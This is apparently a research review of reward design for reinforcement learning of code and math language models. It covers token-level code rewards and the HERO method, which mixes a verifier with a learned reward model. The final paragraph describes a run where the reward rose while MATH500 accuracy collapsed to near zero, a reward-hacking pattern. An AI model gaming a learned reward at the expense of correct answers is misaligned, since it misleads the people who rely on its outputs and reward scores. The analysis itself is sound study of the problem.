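In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on 5,000 examples, rewarding individual tokens. Unit tests had 70% of the reward's weight, and valid syntax, an automatic style checker and a comparison of how data flows through the program had 10% each. The method assigned each penalty to the tokens that caused it where possible, and spread the test result evenly over all the code. The three components added to the tests were not potential-based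 shaping, because the points they add differ between finished programs.

Pass@1 rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, and from 41.3% to 55.6% on a version with more tests. The only comparison is with the untrained model, so these gains don't show that token rewards work better than pass/fail rewards. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues call for experiments that isolate the effect of token rewards.

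The robotics experiment suggests there was a lot of room for simple improvements. The untrained model's programs failed with Python errors, mostly faulty syntax, on 77 of 80 tasks. Training with feedback from a simulator cut those failures to 11 and raised the number of solved tasks from 0 to 14. A pass/fail reward would have given the model little to learn from at first, since no program succeeded, but adding just one reward for code that runs might have achieved much of the gain.

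### Mathematics: a learned score within the verifier's limits

A mathematical verifier is less reliable than a good test suite, because a correct answer can be written in many forms. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) checked 750 answers to problems chosen for being hard to verify. The best rule-based verifier accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, accepted 92% of the right answers at its most lenient setting, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

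Their method, HERO, uses the verifier to sort the answers and the reward model to grade them within each class. Let $u$ be an answer's reward-model score, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest among the answers to the same problem that received the same verdict. The reward is

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer}\\[2pt] 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if the verifier accepts it}\end{cases}$$

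With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the learned score can adjust an answer's reward but never raise a rejected answer above an accepted one.

This limit has less effect when the verifier rejects every answer. GRPO's usual rescaling then scales up the small differences in reward, so the reward model alone determines the update. This helps if the verifier has missed a correct answer, but it risks reinforcing a wrong answer if the reward model prefers one. The reward model was only fairly reliable, ranking an accepted answer above a rejected one 79% of the time on average in groups that contained both.

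The team trained two models with GRPO on 2,000 problems at a time, after a short round of fine-tuning on the models' own correct solutions. The table gives the average percentage correct on four test sets that a verifier scored:

| Model and training problems | Before | Verifier only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, easy to verify | 48.2 | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, hard to verify | 48.2 | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
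| Qwen3-4B-Base, mixed | 48.2 | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to verify | 33.3 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to verify | 33.3 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 33.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 40.2 |

HERO came first in all six comparisons, beating the better single reward by 1.7 to 5.6 points. The way it combines the two rewards seems to matter. A plain weighted sum of verifier and reward model, tried with three weights on Qwen and easy-to-verify problems, reached 58.7 at best, hardly more than the verifier alone. Grading only the rejected answers and giving every accepted one the same reward reached 61.4, so most of HERO's gain came from distinguishing among wrong answers. Replacing the reward model with one ten times as large barely changed the score, which was 62.8.

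HERO also multiplies the rewards for each problem by a weight that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. As written, the weight is the same for every answer in a group, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel it. But Tao and colleagues report that weighting raised the score from 60.8 to 62.0, and from 69.4 to 73.2 on a set of 250 hard-to-verify problems. They may have applied the weights after the division, as their name for the step, advantage reweighting, suggests. If they did not, the differences are variation between equivalent runs.

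Training on the reward model alone also gave a higher verifier score than training on the verifier in four of the six comparisons. Three of those differences, all with OctoThinker, were below one point. The fourth was 7.7 points, with Qwen on hard-to-verify problems, where training on the verifier left the model slightly worse than before.

The team's choice of problems largely explains this. They generated solutions to a larger collection and kept problems whose solutions the verifier had rejected. The verifier's reward therefore provided little useful signal on that data, either because it misread correct answers or because the problems were too difficult. The reward model could still distinguish between answers, and what the trained model learned carried over to tests that the verifier could score properly. The richer reward helped because the direct reward was a faulty measure of correctness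 on these problems.

The 7.7-point lead is uncertain, though, because the published table gives the reward-model run on hard-to-verify problems exactly the same four test scores as the run on mixed problems, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The lead also depends on when training stops. In the team's training curves for reward-model training on hard-to-verify problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 updates. Accuracy on MATH500, one of the four test sets, was about 75% after 50 updates, below 20% after 100 and nearly zero after 150. The published MATH500 score for that run is 79.6%, so it must come from an earlier point in training or from a run that did not collapse. Stopping 100 updates later could have left the reward model far behind the verifier.
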